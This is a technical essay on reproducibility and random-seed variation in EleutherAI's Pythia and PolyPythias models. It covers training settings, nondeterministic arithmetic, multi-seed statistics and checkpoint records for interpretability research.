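The last column reflects how the team divided the work among GPUs. For models up to 2.8B parameters, each GPU held a complete copy of the model and processed its own share of the batch. The 6.9B model needed two GPUs per copy, and the 12B model needed four. These arrangements should give the same results in exact arithmetic, but they change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding.

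The learning rate is a more serious problem for claims about scale, because it falls more than eightfold as the models grow. For example, *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) measures how widely the weights in certain matrices are spread at the end of training, and finds that the spread changes across five Pythia sizes. But the spread also has a correlation of 0.94 with the square root of the learning rate divided by the weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step). With only five models and four distinct combinations of settings, a researcher can't tell how much of the trend is due to size itself, or conclude that large models naturally have more tightly clustered weights.

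A researcher can avoid some of this by comparing models that share a peak rate. The best set is probably 14M, 31M and 70M, with the 14M and 31M repositories as corrected in February 2026. All three have six layers and a peak rate of 0.001, and they differ mainly in width. The 410M and 1B models also share a rate, as do the 6.9B and 12B models, but each pair involves one of the exceptions below.

### The 1B model's number format

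EleutherAI trained most Pythia models in fp16, a 16-bit number format. The README gives one exception: EleutherAI trained the 1B model in bf16, another 16-bit format, because the fp16 run had an "irreconcilable loss spike late in training". A loss spike is a sudden rise in the model's prediction error.

The two formats divide their 16 bits differently. The largest number fp16 can hold is 65,504, while bf16 goes up to about 3 × 10³⁸. But bf16 is coarser, and its neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, compared with 1/1,024 in fp16. A large intermediate value that overflows in fp16 will usually fit in bf16, but it will be rounded more.

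Training in fp16 also needs loss scaling, in which the software multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients (the numbers that determine each weight update) don't round to zero. If a gradient then overflows, the software discards that update and lowers the factor. The number of updates applied to an fp16 model may therefore be slightly lower than its step number. Training in bf16 normally doesn't need loss scaling.

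This exception affects comparisons between the 1B model and its neighbours. The 410M and 1B models share a learning rate, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size because their number formats and shapes also differ. The 1B model has 16 layers, while the models on either side have 24. If a mechanism is missing only at 1B, a researcher can't tell from Pythia alone which difference is responsible. Comparisons between checkpoints of the 1B model are much safer.

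The README names only the standard 1B model as an exception, which leaves some doubt about whether the deduplicated 1B model is also one. Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests*, a list of the questions and bug reports on Pythia's GitHub page, includes an issue in which a user asked which format the deduplicated models used.

### The largest models' initialization

A model's initialization is the set of random weights it starts from. GPT-NeoX, the EleutherAI library used to train Pythia, has a "small-init" option that makes the starting weights less spread out in wider models. In the copy of the code at *NEOX / megatron /model*, their standard deviation is √(2/(5*d*)), where *d* is the model's width. This is 0.028 for Pythia's 70M model and 0.0099 for its 6.9B model.

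The 6.9B model was apparently initialized differently. GitHub issue 135, which was still open when Ecosyste.ms listed it, is titled "Inconsistent init methods of pythia-6.9b model". The Weibull study also treats that model's initialization as different from those of the 70M to 1B models. The evidence about the 12B model is weaker. A note on Pythia Paths, a website about the suite's released records, describes both the 6.9B and 12B configurations as missing an initialization value, but it cites issue 135, whose title mentions only the 6.9B model. Anyone who needs to be sure about the 12B model can check its configuration file.

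If a configuration file omits a setting, the training code uses its default. For example, a common default for weight initialization is a fixed standard deviation of 0.02, about twice what small-init would give the 6.9B model. Readers could find the actual default in the code at the commit used for training.

The difference in starting weights matters most for claims about early training. If a circuit forms later in the 6.9B model than in the 1.4B model, the starting weights may be a cause, along with size and learning rate. The difference also directly affects comparisons of untrained models. Its effect on finished models may be small, but there is little evidence either way. Leaving the 6.9B model out of the Weibull study raised the correlation only from 0.94 to 0.97.

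For an untrained Pythia control, loading the released step-0 checkpoint is safer than building a new model from Pythia's configuration on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face user jacobpfau reported in *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme* that building from the configuration gives a very different initialization from the one EleutherAI used.

### What to record

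Biderman and colleagues published a table of configuration values, with a dash beside each setting that differs between models. The number format (fp16) and the initialization (small-init) have no dash, indicating that they were the same for every model. The weight decay is also in doubt, because the table gives 0.01 but *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* gives 0.1. A user once opened an issue about the value. In the Weibull study's formula, a tenfold error in weight decay would change the predicted spread of the weights by a factor of about three.

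A suite therefore needs a separate record for each model, not just one table for all of them. The training software should write as much of each record as possible, because people make mistakes when they record settings from memory.

| Record | What to write down | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One full file per model, with all defaults filled in | A missing line changes the initialization and nobody notices |
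| Code | The commit hash and any edits made after it | A setting has the same name but a different effect in another version |
| Container | The Dockerfile and the hash of the finished image | A later group builds the wrong environment |
| Libraries | Exact versions, including GPU drivers and attention code | Updated software chooses different calculations |
| Accelerators | Type, memory and number; how the model and batch were divided among them | A rerun adds numbers in a different order |
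| Numerical precision | The format for weights, activations, gradients and sums; loss-scaling settings | A difference in format looks like an effect of size |
| Restarts | Step, time, reason, checkpoint used and anything changed | A jump in the results has no visible cause |
| Skipped batches and updates | The step and the text involved | Two models saw different data, as happened with BLOOM |
| Loss spikes | When each began and ended, how high the loss went, what the team did | A researcher mistakes recovery from a spike for the learning of a skill |

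A version number for the code doesn't always identify the software environment. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, one person's account of trying to repeat Pythia runs, reports that version 1.0 of GPT-NeoX contained two Dockerfiles (recipes for building a software environment). One used PyTorch 1.13 with CUDA 11.7 and the other PyTorch 1.10 with CUDA 11.1. Stella Biderman had to confirm that EleutherAI had used the older pair. A line in the original record would have answered the question without relying on her memory.

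A configuration file needs an accompanying commit hash because the code determines what its settings mean. In OLMo-core, the training library for Ai2's OLMo models, *Source code for olmo_core.nn.transformer.init* names each initialization scheme, such as "llama" or "fan_in", and computes the standard deviation for each part of the network. Without that code, a reader learns very little from seeing "fan_in" in a configuration file. A setting may also fail to take effect. Someone reported in Pythia's issue list that the setting for gradient accumulation, which splits a batch into smaller portions, "doesn't do anything". It is therefore better to record what the software did than the settings someone requested.

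Small academic projects need these records too. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 models with GPT-2 small's architecture on five kinds of text, using five seeds for each. The models shared a training recipe, but its update budget amounted to 6.8 passes over the Python data and only 0.35 over the assembly code. The runs for one seed also used differently prepared documents, and Parra didn't keep their logs. The paper discloses all of this, so readers can allow for it, but nobody can now check whether those runs went through the same number of updates as the others.

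### Logs and logbooks

A reference model should have both a training log and a logbook. The training log usually contains measurements that software saves automatically, such as the loss, the learning rate and the size of the gradients, while the logbook contains what people noticed and decided. Readers can see from a curve that the loss jumped at some step, but they need the logbook to learn that an engineer then restarted the run on different machines.

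EleutherAI published Pythia's logs in a public project on Weights & Biases, a website that stores and plots training measurements. Pythia's README calls the project "messy!" and offers a "rough and partial" list of which log belongs to which model. The list covers seven of the sixteen models in the main suite. Several logs also have old model names, such as "800M" and "125M", because EleutherAI renamed the models in January 2023 after changing how it counted parameters. Several users have asked on GitHub for loss curves or training logs, which suggests that the published logs are hard to find.

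The gaps make small anomalies hard to explain. One user reported that the step-0 and step-1 weights were identical in every Pythia model. The learning rate may have started at exactly zero, or loss scaling may have discarded the first update. A log of the learning rate and skipped updates would show which happened. The record of the 1B model's loss spike is also incomplete. The README gives the reason for changing the number format, but not the step at which the fp16 run failed or what the team tried first.

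Storing the configuration in the log itself keeps the two from becoming separated. The page Igoro, in *Igoro's group workspace*, shows the log of a run with about 20 billion parameters, which includes the whole configuration file and its comments. The settings are much better evidence than the comments. For example, the heading is "GPT-2 pretraining setup", but the model has 44 layers and is far larger than any GPT-2, so the heading is presumably left over from an older file.

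Meta published the best-known training logbook in 2022, with its OPT models. While training the 175-billion-parameter version, engineers recorded failed machines, diverging losses and their attempts to fix both. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Outsiders can use the logbook to see when the team intervened and why. But most of the checkpoints are private, so an interpretability researcher can read about an event without being able to examine the model before and after it.

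Marin, Stanford's open model project, comes closer to what a reference model needs. Its researchers open a public GitHub issue for each experiment, link it to the code and live measurements, and write a retrospective after a major run. The retrospective for the 32B model describes repeated loss spikes that led the team to change the architecture partway through training. Anyone comparing checkpoints from before and after that change needs to know about it. For interpretability, combining Pythia's well-organized checkpoints with Marin's style of record-keeping would be better than either alone.

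### Why the same recipe can give different weights

A group that has every item in the table above and trains the model again will probably still get different weights, because computers round the results of their sums.

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers this format can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. The result of a calculation can therefore depend on the order of operations, even though each order is repeatable. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

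Parallel hardware often changes this order. For example, a batch might produce four gradients for one weight: 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1. A single GPU that adds them in that order gets 1. If one GPU adds the two large numbers and another adds the two small ones, they get 0 and 2, for a total of 2. Real gradients rarely differ this much in size, so the errors are usually tiny, but training involves an enormous number of these sums.

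The order of additions can change at several levels. Inside a GPU, thousands of threads compute parts of a sum, and some operations add these parts in the order the threads finish. The software may also choose a different method of multiplying matrices for another GPU model or batch shape. The GPUs then combine their results in an order that depends on how many there are and how they are connected. A research group with too few GPUs has to use gradient accumulation, where each GPU processes its share of the batch in several portions and sums their gradients locally first.

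*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* measured some of these effects. Its author started from the released step-0 checkpoint of the deduplicated 2.8B model, so the initial weights were the same, and compared the results with EleutherAI's later checkpoints. EleutherAI had used 64 GPUs without gradient accumulation. The distances below are between the new weights and the released ones. They come from runs on the standard Pile, which gave closer matches than the deduplicated version.

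| GPUs | Sequences per GPU at a time | Accumulation steps | Distance from the released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A40 | 4 | 32 | 3.75 |
| 8 A40 | 8 | 16 | 2.72 |
| 8 A100 | 16 | 8 | 2.69 |
| 16 A40 | 8 | 8 | 2.36 |

The author concluded that accumulation mattered most, but the table only partly supports this. Halving the accumulation steps from 16 to 8 made almost no difference on eight GPUs, but the distance fell when the number of GPUs was also doubled, so the number of GPUs may matter too. The author attributed the effect to a difference in rounding, but this explanation came from the AI model Claude and none of the runs tested it. Changing the GPU type, the attention code or the PyTorch and CUDA versions had very little effect.

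Small differences grow as training continues. The same author retrained the deduplicated 70M model and compared all its weights with the released ones by cosine similarity, where 1 means the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. The similarity was 0.9999 at step 128, 0.990 at step 512 and 0.933 at step 1,000. The two models had therefore diverged noticeably within the first 1% of the full run's 143,000 steps.

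Models that start from the same weights but end up different can also give different experimental results. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) gives an example from subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for an animal and trained students on number sequences the teachers generated. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up preferring the animal more than any control student did. When they shared initial weights but not data order, only 47% did, and the typical effect among these successful students was 6 percentage points instead of 35. A researcher who replaces the original model with a retrained one could therefore get a weaker result from a correctly run experiment,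 although the retrained model would at least share the original's data order.

### Training that repeats exactly

A team can run a training job twice on the same machines and get identical weights, which is called bitwise reproducibility. To do this, the team has to fix every source of randomness, supply the data in the same order, keep the same number and arrangement of GPUs, and avoid operations that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. PyTorch has a setting that selects deterministic operations where it can and raises an error for operations known to have no deterministic version. According to the PyTorch documentation, deterministic operations are often slower, and results may still differ between releases or types of hardware.

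Besides accepting slower operations, a team that wants identical weights can't move to a larger cluster halfway through training or carry on with fewer GPUs when a machine fails. It also has to restore the complete training state after each interruption. Real projects can achieve this, since Levanter, the training library behind Marin, promises bitwise-identical results on Google's TPU chips even when a run stops and resumes. However, that promise doesn't help a laboratory that has only GPUs.

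Recent work has made more progress on reproducing a model's outputs than on reproducing its training. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked a large model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server grouped requests into batches of varying size, which changed the order of addition. When they used operations that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fixed-order version took 42 seconds instead of 26. In *Verde*, Arun and colleagues (2025) addressed the harder problem of different hardware with a library that makes different types of GPU add numbers in the same order. Neither project set out to retrain a model from an old recipe, and a new library can't recover the order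 of addition that EleutherAI's GPUs used in 2023.

Most interpretability researchers need the released weights and don't have to reproduce a whole training run exactly. They should treat a retrained model as a different model, even if it has the same seed. Exactness matters more when researchers restart training partway through to test the effect of a change. In the pronoun experiment, Biderman and colleagues compared their altered runs with the original models. Rounding differences are unlikely to explain a fall in bias across several model sizes, but they could easily produce a small effect in a single model. Researchers can check for this by running a second branch from the same checkpoint, on the same hardware, with the training text unchanged. Any difference between that branch and the original model shows how much the restart alone changed.

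Developers could make such experiments easier by testing a restart before they release a model. Pythia Paths proposes replaying a single step from a saved state and checking that the loss and the resulting state match the original. This would take minutes on the cluster used to train the suite, but would be much harder once the team no longer had those machines.

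## Deciding how many seeds to train and what they can show

Rounding alone can make one recipe produce slightly different models. Changing the seed makes them differ much more, and developers of reference models vary it deliberately. If ten models from one recipe all contain a circuit, the recipe probably tends to produce it. If only one does, a researcher who studied only that model would have described a chance result, not something the recipe tends to produce.

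### What a seed fixes

A computer's random-number generator follows a fixed rule, so it produces the same list of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Training software uses these numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the training data. Some training recipes also use them for dropout, but Pythia doesn't use dropout.

In Pythia, a new shuffle seed changes the training sequences themselves as well as their order. As van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) explain in *PolyPythias*, their paper on the suite's extra seeds, GPT-NeoX shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed gives each document new neighbours. They therefore prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order".

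If a single seed controls both the initial weights and the data order, either could cause a difference between two runs. Suppose a circuit forms in layer 3 in one run and layer 4 in another. Training more runs with new seeds won't show which one caused the difference, because both change every time. The developers need separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order, so that they can change one and hold the other fixed.

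A fuller design trains a model with every combination of initial weights and data shuffle, so three of each make nine runs. If the initial weights determine the circuit's layer, the three runs that share them will have the circuit in the same layer whatever the shuffle. The grid can also show whether the shuffle matters for some initial weights and not for others. Nine runs that each use one seed for both the weights and the shuffle take the same compute, but they can't show whether the layer depends on the weights, the shuffle or a combination of the two.

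PolyPythias includes runs that vary a single source of randomness, but only at 160M. The list of released models has three runs marked "only data" and three marked "only parameters", in addition to the main set, where both vary. With the default 160M model, that makes four runs for each source. The paper's main comparisons use the runs where both vary, so these six models are a good opportunity for further study by others. There is reason to expect data order to matter, because in Tang and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, changing it sharply weakened the effect even when teacher and student had the same initial weights.

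Analysis tools have seeds too, and a single seed can control more than one source of variation. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), one seed sets an SAE's initial weights and also selects the text used to train and evaluate it. The SAE training results were robust across two seeds, so this did little harm. If they had differed, nobody could have told whether the initial weights or the text was responsible.

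### The first multi-seed studies

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) gave an early warning about relying on one run. They trained small convolutional and recurrent text classifiers ten times each with different seeds, then ranked the words in each test text by their apparent importance to the model's decision. On average, 40–60% of the top-ranked words differed between seeds. Accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for the convolutional models.

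The units in that study are words in the input, so the figure doesn't mean that half of a network's neurons or circuits change with the seed. Madhyastha and Jain saw similar patterns with three ways of scoring importance: attention weights, gradients, and a simple substitute model fitted around each prediction. But these scores are only rough guides to what a model uses, so they may cause some of the disagreement themselves.

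Researchers then began to release sets of larger models. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced 25 copies of BERT-base, a Google model that fills in missing words. Before that, researchers studying the one original BERT could not easily tell whether a result came from its design or from a quirk of that copy. Stanford's GPT-2 replicas, also from 2021, added many checkpoints for a model that predicts the next token. The figures below come from van der Wal and colleagues.

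| Release | Sizes | Runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | One (BERT-base) | 25 | The final one for each run; 28 intermediate ones for five runs |
| Stanford's GPT-2 replicas | 124M, 355M | 10 in total | 600 per run |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size, plus the six special runs at 160M | 154 per run |

They also mention ten 7B models with the Llama 2 design, trained with different seeds on 210 billion tokens. That set would be the most useful for questions about scale, but its developers had not released it.

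### PolyPythias

For PolyPythias, the team trained nine new runs at each of five sizes, which makes ten per size with the existing Pythia models. The new runs use the same code, hyperparameters and standard version of the Pile. The team also released the shuffled data for each seed, so researchers can find out what any of the models read. (At 14M and 31M, a reported dataset mix-up complicates comparisons with the default runs.)

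The ten runs at each size mostly reached similar accuracy but did not give the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement with the default run peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. The team suspects that the early peak occurred because the models all started out with the same wrong answers, so the later figure is more informative. Two runs can have the same score and get noticeably different questions right, so similar accuracy is poor evidence that they use the same mechanism.

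Training went wrong in two of the 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, which were the only outliers and the only runs with loss spikes. The team called a run an outlier if its final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size, using four tasks on which the models beat chance.

The team looked for warning signs in the weights. They summarised each checkpoint with statistics such as the average size of the weights, and fitted a model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers left one state too early, never made the usual next step, and later returned to earlier states. These differences appeared long before accuracy dropped. However, reliable predictions of final performance needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, when 84% of the run is already complete. The prediction method was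 also based on only ten 410M runs, and two failures accounted for much of the variation, so it needs testing on new runs.

Two failures in ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with an exact 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. Even so, a researcher picking one of these 410M runs at random would have had a one-in-five chance of studying a damaged model without knowing it. The best practice is to keep outliers in the release, label them, and report results with and without them, because dropping them without saying so makes the recipe look more reliable than it is.

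### In what sense can two models share a mechanism?

A researcher has to decide what would count as the same circuit before counting how many seeds contain it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways mechanisms can correspond. The evidence in the last column follows from the form of each claim.

| Respect | What the claim looks like | Evidence it needs |
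|---|---|---|
| Functional | Heads that do X exist in all these models | The same test for X in every model, preferably with interventions that show the heads matter |
| Positional | They sit about halfway up | Final weights from several seeds; no checkpoints |
| Developmental | They appear after about 2 billion tokens | Checkpoints from every run, closely spaced around the change |
| Relational | They sit one layer above heads that do Y | A map of how the components connect in each model |
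| Configurational | They occupy the same region of weight space | The weights, and a way of comparing regions between models |

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so it isn't on this list. Nothing in a standard transformer makes head 2 different from head 5 before training, so there is no reason to expect the numbers to match across seeds. Layer numbers are meaningful because later layers work on the output of earlier ones.

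Trott accepts that only function is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Comparing them in the other four respects is still informative, because it can show that two models reach the same result at different times or in different places. Trott also argues that even if automated tools soon find the circuits in any new model, so that nobody needs to generalize from old ones, researchers would still need a way to describe how all those circuits resemble each other. That is a good reason for scientists to compare circuits across models, though it would matter less to a company that only wants to check the one model it sells.

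#### When heads form, and where

Trott tried two of these comparisons on "1-back" heads, which attend mostly to the token just before the current one. A head's score for a text is the average share of attention it gives from each token, starting with the second, to the token just before it. He computed this score for the nine new seeds at 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, using ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

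The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14M models, for instance, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

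The correlations are less precise than they seem because Trott used 16 checkpoints, with few after step 1,000. Two curves that stay low, rise between the same few checkpoints and then flatten out will correlate strongly, even if one rose several hundred steps before the other.

The agreement does help with the earlier example about induction circuits, where either the data or the learning-rate schedule could explain a shared timing. The new seeds use different batches, so a particular stretch of text is now an unlikely explanation for the timing of 1-back heads. The schedule is still a possible explanation, because the learning rate in the *Pythia* configuration rises over the first 1% of training, or 1,430 steps, and the heads appear around the same time. More seeds can't show whether the warm-up causes this timing, because every seed uses the same schedule. Testing that would require training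 a few small models with a longer or shorter warm-up.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how far apart each model placed the two uses and checked how well these distances predicted people's judgments of whether the meanings were related. They also looked for heads that attended from "lamb" to the word before it. In the default 14M model, disabling two such heads in layer 3 made the predictions worse.

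They also searched for these heads in the nine other 14M seeds, at all 154 checkpoints, but did not disable them there. The largest changes in attention always came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. A paper based on the default model alone could have wrongly reported the layer as a property of Pythia-14M.

Rivière and Trott say the seeds were trained on identical batches, which would mean that the initial weights explain the head's two positions. But van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, state that batch composition varied too. If so, either difference could have changed the head's position. Runs that vary only one of them might show which did, but these exist only at 160M, so someone would first have to check whether the same split occurs at that size.

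### Neurons and SAE features

Single neurons match less often than heads do. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the activations of every pair of neurons correlated across five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds, using 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons were "universal", meaning they had counterparts in other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. Most of these had a clear interpretation. Some switched off attention heads, and others raised or lowered the model's certainty about the next token.

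This strict test may find no match when one model uses a single neuron for a concept and another spreads the same concept over five. The low figure therefore limits claims about individual neurons more than claims about the models' abilities.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked the neurons that do match, called universal neurons, through training in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of those found at one stage were still universal at the next. Disabling them significantly increased the models' prediction error. These neurons are probably the best place to start when choosing which ones to study in a reference model.

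Larger structures look more consistent across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the internal organization of a language model developed, and the overall shape was very similar in four seeds. But one structure, which the paper calls the "spacing fin", went through a certain stage in only two of them. The team didn't know why, and had examined seed 1 much more closely than the others. Such uneven attention is a common weakness in multi-seed work. Researchers develop their method on one run and check the rest quickly, so they are more likely to notice what the other runs share with the first than what is unique to them.

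SAEs add another source of variation, because they can differ even when the model doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the seed for the SAE's initial weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found similar differences in three language models and several SAE designs, though an older design, ReLU with an L1 penalty, was more stable than the newer TopK. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

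*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the result look less alarming. For each feature, it estimates the probability that an independently trained SAE would contain a similar one. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

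Gerasimov and colleagues also used artificial data to show how instability can arise. Suppose a model stores information in a plane. An SAE needs two directions to describe a point in that plane, but many pairs will do. One seed might produce features pointing north and east, while another produces features pointing north-east and north-west. Neither feature from the first SAE matches one from the second, but both pairs describe the same plane. Researchers can detect this agreement by comparing whole planes, or *subspaces*, instead of individual features.

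A study comparing features across seeds of a reference model needs several SAE seeds as well. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between SAEs trained on two different models is no evidence that the models differ. Training another SAE takes much less compute than training another model, so there is little excuse for publishing a claim about one feature without checking whether it reappears in other SAE seeds.

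### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a researcher finds an effect in all n runs. This doesn't prove that every run of the recipe would show it. If a share p of all possible runs lack the effect, the probability that n independent runs all have it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this probability less than 5% are hard to believe, so the 95% upper bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten runs, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so up to 26% of runs could lack the effect. The table also covers two related questions.

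| Runs | Upper bound on the share lacking an effect seen in all of them | Chance of seeing only one of two equally common outcomes | Uncertainty in an average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | Unknown |
| 3 | 63% | 25% | ±2.5 |
| 5 | 45% | 6% | ±1.2 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.2% | ±0.7 |
| 25 | 11% | Almost zero | ±0.4 |

The third column applies to cases like the 14M heads, which form in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise. With three seeds, a researcher has a one-in-four chance of seeing only one of these layers and wrongly reporting that the heads always form there. The last column gives the usual 95% interval for the average of a measurement, such as accuracy or the step at which a circuit forms. It assumes that the values are roughly normally distributed, which may not hold if a couple of runs fail.

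A few seeds can be enough to disprove a claim, but they are too few to show that something nearly always happens. One clear counterexample refutes "this head is always in layer 3". To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs lack an effect, a researcher would need 59 runs without an exception, which is more than any public suite has at one model size.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent draws from the same recipe. Several common habits break this assumption:

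- Counting checkpoints. The 154 checkpoints of one Pythia model come from one run, so they count once.
- Counting pairs. Ten runs make 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them.
- Mixing in runs that share a source of randomness. Three runs with the same initial weights are a sample of three shuffles and only one initialization.
- Leaving out failures. If a team discards runs with loss spikes, its bound applies only to runs without loss spikes.

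The researcher also has to fix the test in advance, because adjusting the search until it finds a suitable head in every seed guarantees a result of ten seeds out of ten.

When an effect appears in only some of the runs, an exact confidence interval for a proportion can replace the bound. For more complicated measurements, *The MultiBERTs* introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the seeds and test examples. None of these methods covers other training recipes, so an effect that appears in all ten Pythia runs gives no statistical guarantee about Olmo. They also don't cover the run-to-run noise of any later fine-tuning, which needs its own repeats.

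### What the extra runs cost

*Pythia* lists the time needed to train each size, in hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. The last column is that time multiplied by nine, the number of new runs per size in PolyPythias.

| Model | A100-hours for one run | A100-hours for nine more |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 510 | 4,590 |
| 160M | 1,030 | 9,270 |
| 410M | 2,540 | 22,860 |
| 1B | 4,830 | 43,470 |
| 1.4B | 7,120 | 64,080 |
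| 2.8B | 14,240 | 128,160 |
| 6.9B | 33,500 | 301,500 |
| 12B | 72,300 | 650,700 |

Training nine extra seeds at each of 70M, 160M and 410M would take about 36,700 GPU-hours, roughly half of a single 12B run. Pythia's developers estimated that 25 seeds would cost $10 million. If that figure was for one copy of the whole suite, the rate was about $3 per GPU-hour, and the extra small-model seeds would cost about $110,000. The large models accounted for almost all of the expense that deterred the developers.

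Training both versions of the suite twice took 544,280 A100-hours, so the extra small runs would have added about 7%.

For a new suite, ten runs at each small size seems a sensible default. Going from five runs to ten lowers the upper bound from 45% to 26%, but the next fifteen lower it only to 11%. A developer with compute left over would probably learn more from a 3 × 3 grid of weights and shuffles at one small size, or from a second and third run at 1B. Two more 1B runs would take 9,660 hours, about as many as nine runs at 160M. Three runs are too few to estimate how often something happens, but they can reveal that a supposedly general finding fails when the model gets bigger.

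### What small models' seeds can show about large ones

The largest PolyPythias models have 410M parameters, while the largest Pythia model is about 30 times bigger. Researchers would like to measure variation between seeds in small models, which take less compute to train, and assume that large models vary in the same way. The evidence for this assumption is mixed.

Some broad patterns carry over between model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from each model's activations. The learning curves were very similar across sizes, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. The researchers conclude that small models are a strong guide to the stability of larger ones. That seems too confident beyond their five sizes, particularly since most learning curves rise and then flatten.

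Larger models make more consistent predictions across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five PolyPythias seeds at each size on 4,662 tokens of text. For each token, it measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions. This divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over every possible next token, where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give that token. It is zero if the predictions are identical and larger the more they differ.

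For the first 16 steps, the models trained from different seeds all gave nearly equal probability to every token. By about step 256 they had become very similar, because they had all learned how common each token is and were mostly ignoring context. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 as each began to use context in its own way. After that, the larger models slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest ones hardly did and finished about as far apart as they had started. Predictions stayed less consistent across seeds for rare words and content words, such as nouns and verbs, than for common words and function words.

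Seeds at 14M therefore probably overstate how much the predictions of larger models vary. The difference between sizes may be even greater than the study suggests. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and seed 3 is one of the two failed runs at 410M, so it may have made that size look less consistent than it normally is.

Failure rates in small models can also underestimate the risk for larger ones. None of the 40 runs from 14M to 160M failed, compared with two of the ten at 410M. If every run had been equally likely to fail, both failures would have occurred at the largest size only about 4% of the time. The first attempt at Pythia's 1B model, trained in fp16, also had a loss spike. This is too little evidence to estimate how failure rates change with size, but it is enough to doubt that a recipe is stable when it has been tested only on ten tiny models.

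The smallest models may also lack the mechanism that a researcher cares about. Rivière and Trott found that the attention heads for ambiguous words in the default 14M model worked only in narrow circumstances. None handled both a change in the disambiguating word's position and a change from an adjective to a verb, while some heads in the 410M model did. Disabling heads also did about 30 times more damage at 14M, perhaps because 410M has 16 times as many heads and some can compensate for others. Nine more seeds at 14M can show how reliably the narrow heads form, but they provide no evidence about the more general heads.

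For models above 410M, researchers have to use the models that already exist. The deduplicated version of each Pythia model is a poor substitute for a second seed, since its data differ as well, but a finding that holds in both versions is at least not peculiar to one set of weights. A researcher can also use the small models to make a specific prediction, such as that a head will form between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and then test it once at 12B. If the prediction holds, the paper should report ten runs at 160M and one at 12B rather than eleven models, because by the formula above, a single success at 12B is still consistent with up to 95% of 12B runs turning out differently.

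## Saving, naming and identifying checkpoints

Suppose a researcher predicts that an attention head will form between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 in Pythia's 12B model. To test this, the researcher needs checkpoints from around those steps and confidence that the file labelled "step1000" holds the model from step 1,000. Pythia has few checkpoints from the stage when several circuits form, and users have found that some checkpoints were missing, duplicated or copied from another run.

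### What a complete checkpoint contains

Most published checkpoints contain only weights. These are enough to run the model, read its activations, disable its components or fine-tune it, but continuing the original training run exactly requires the rest of the training state.

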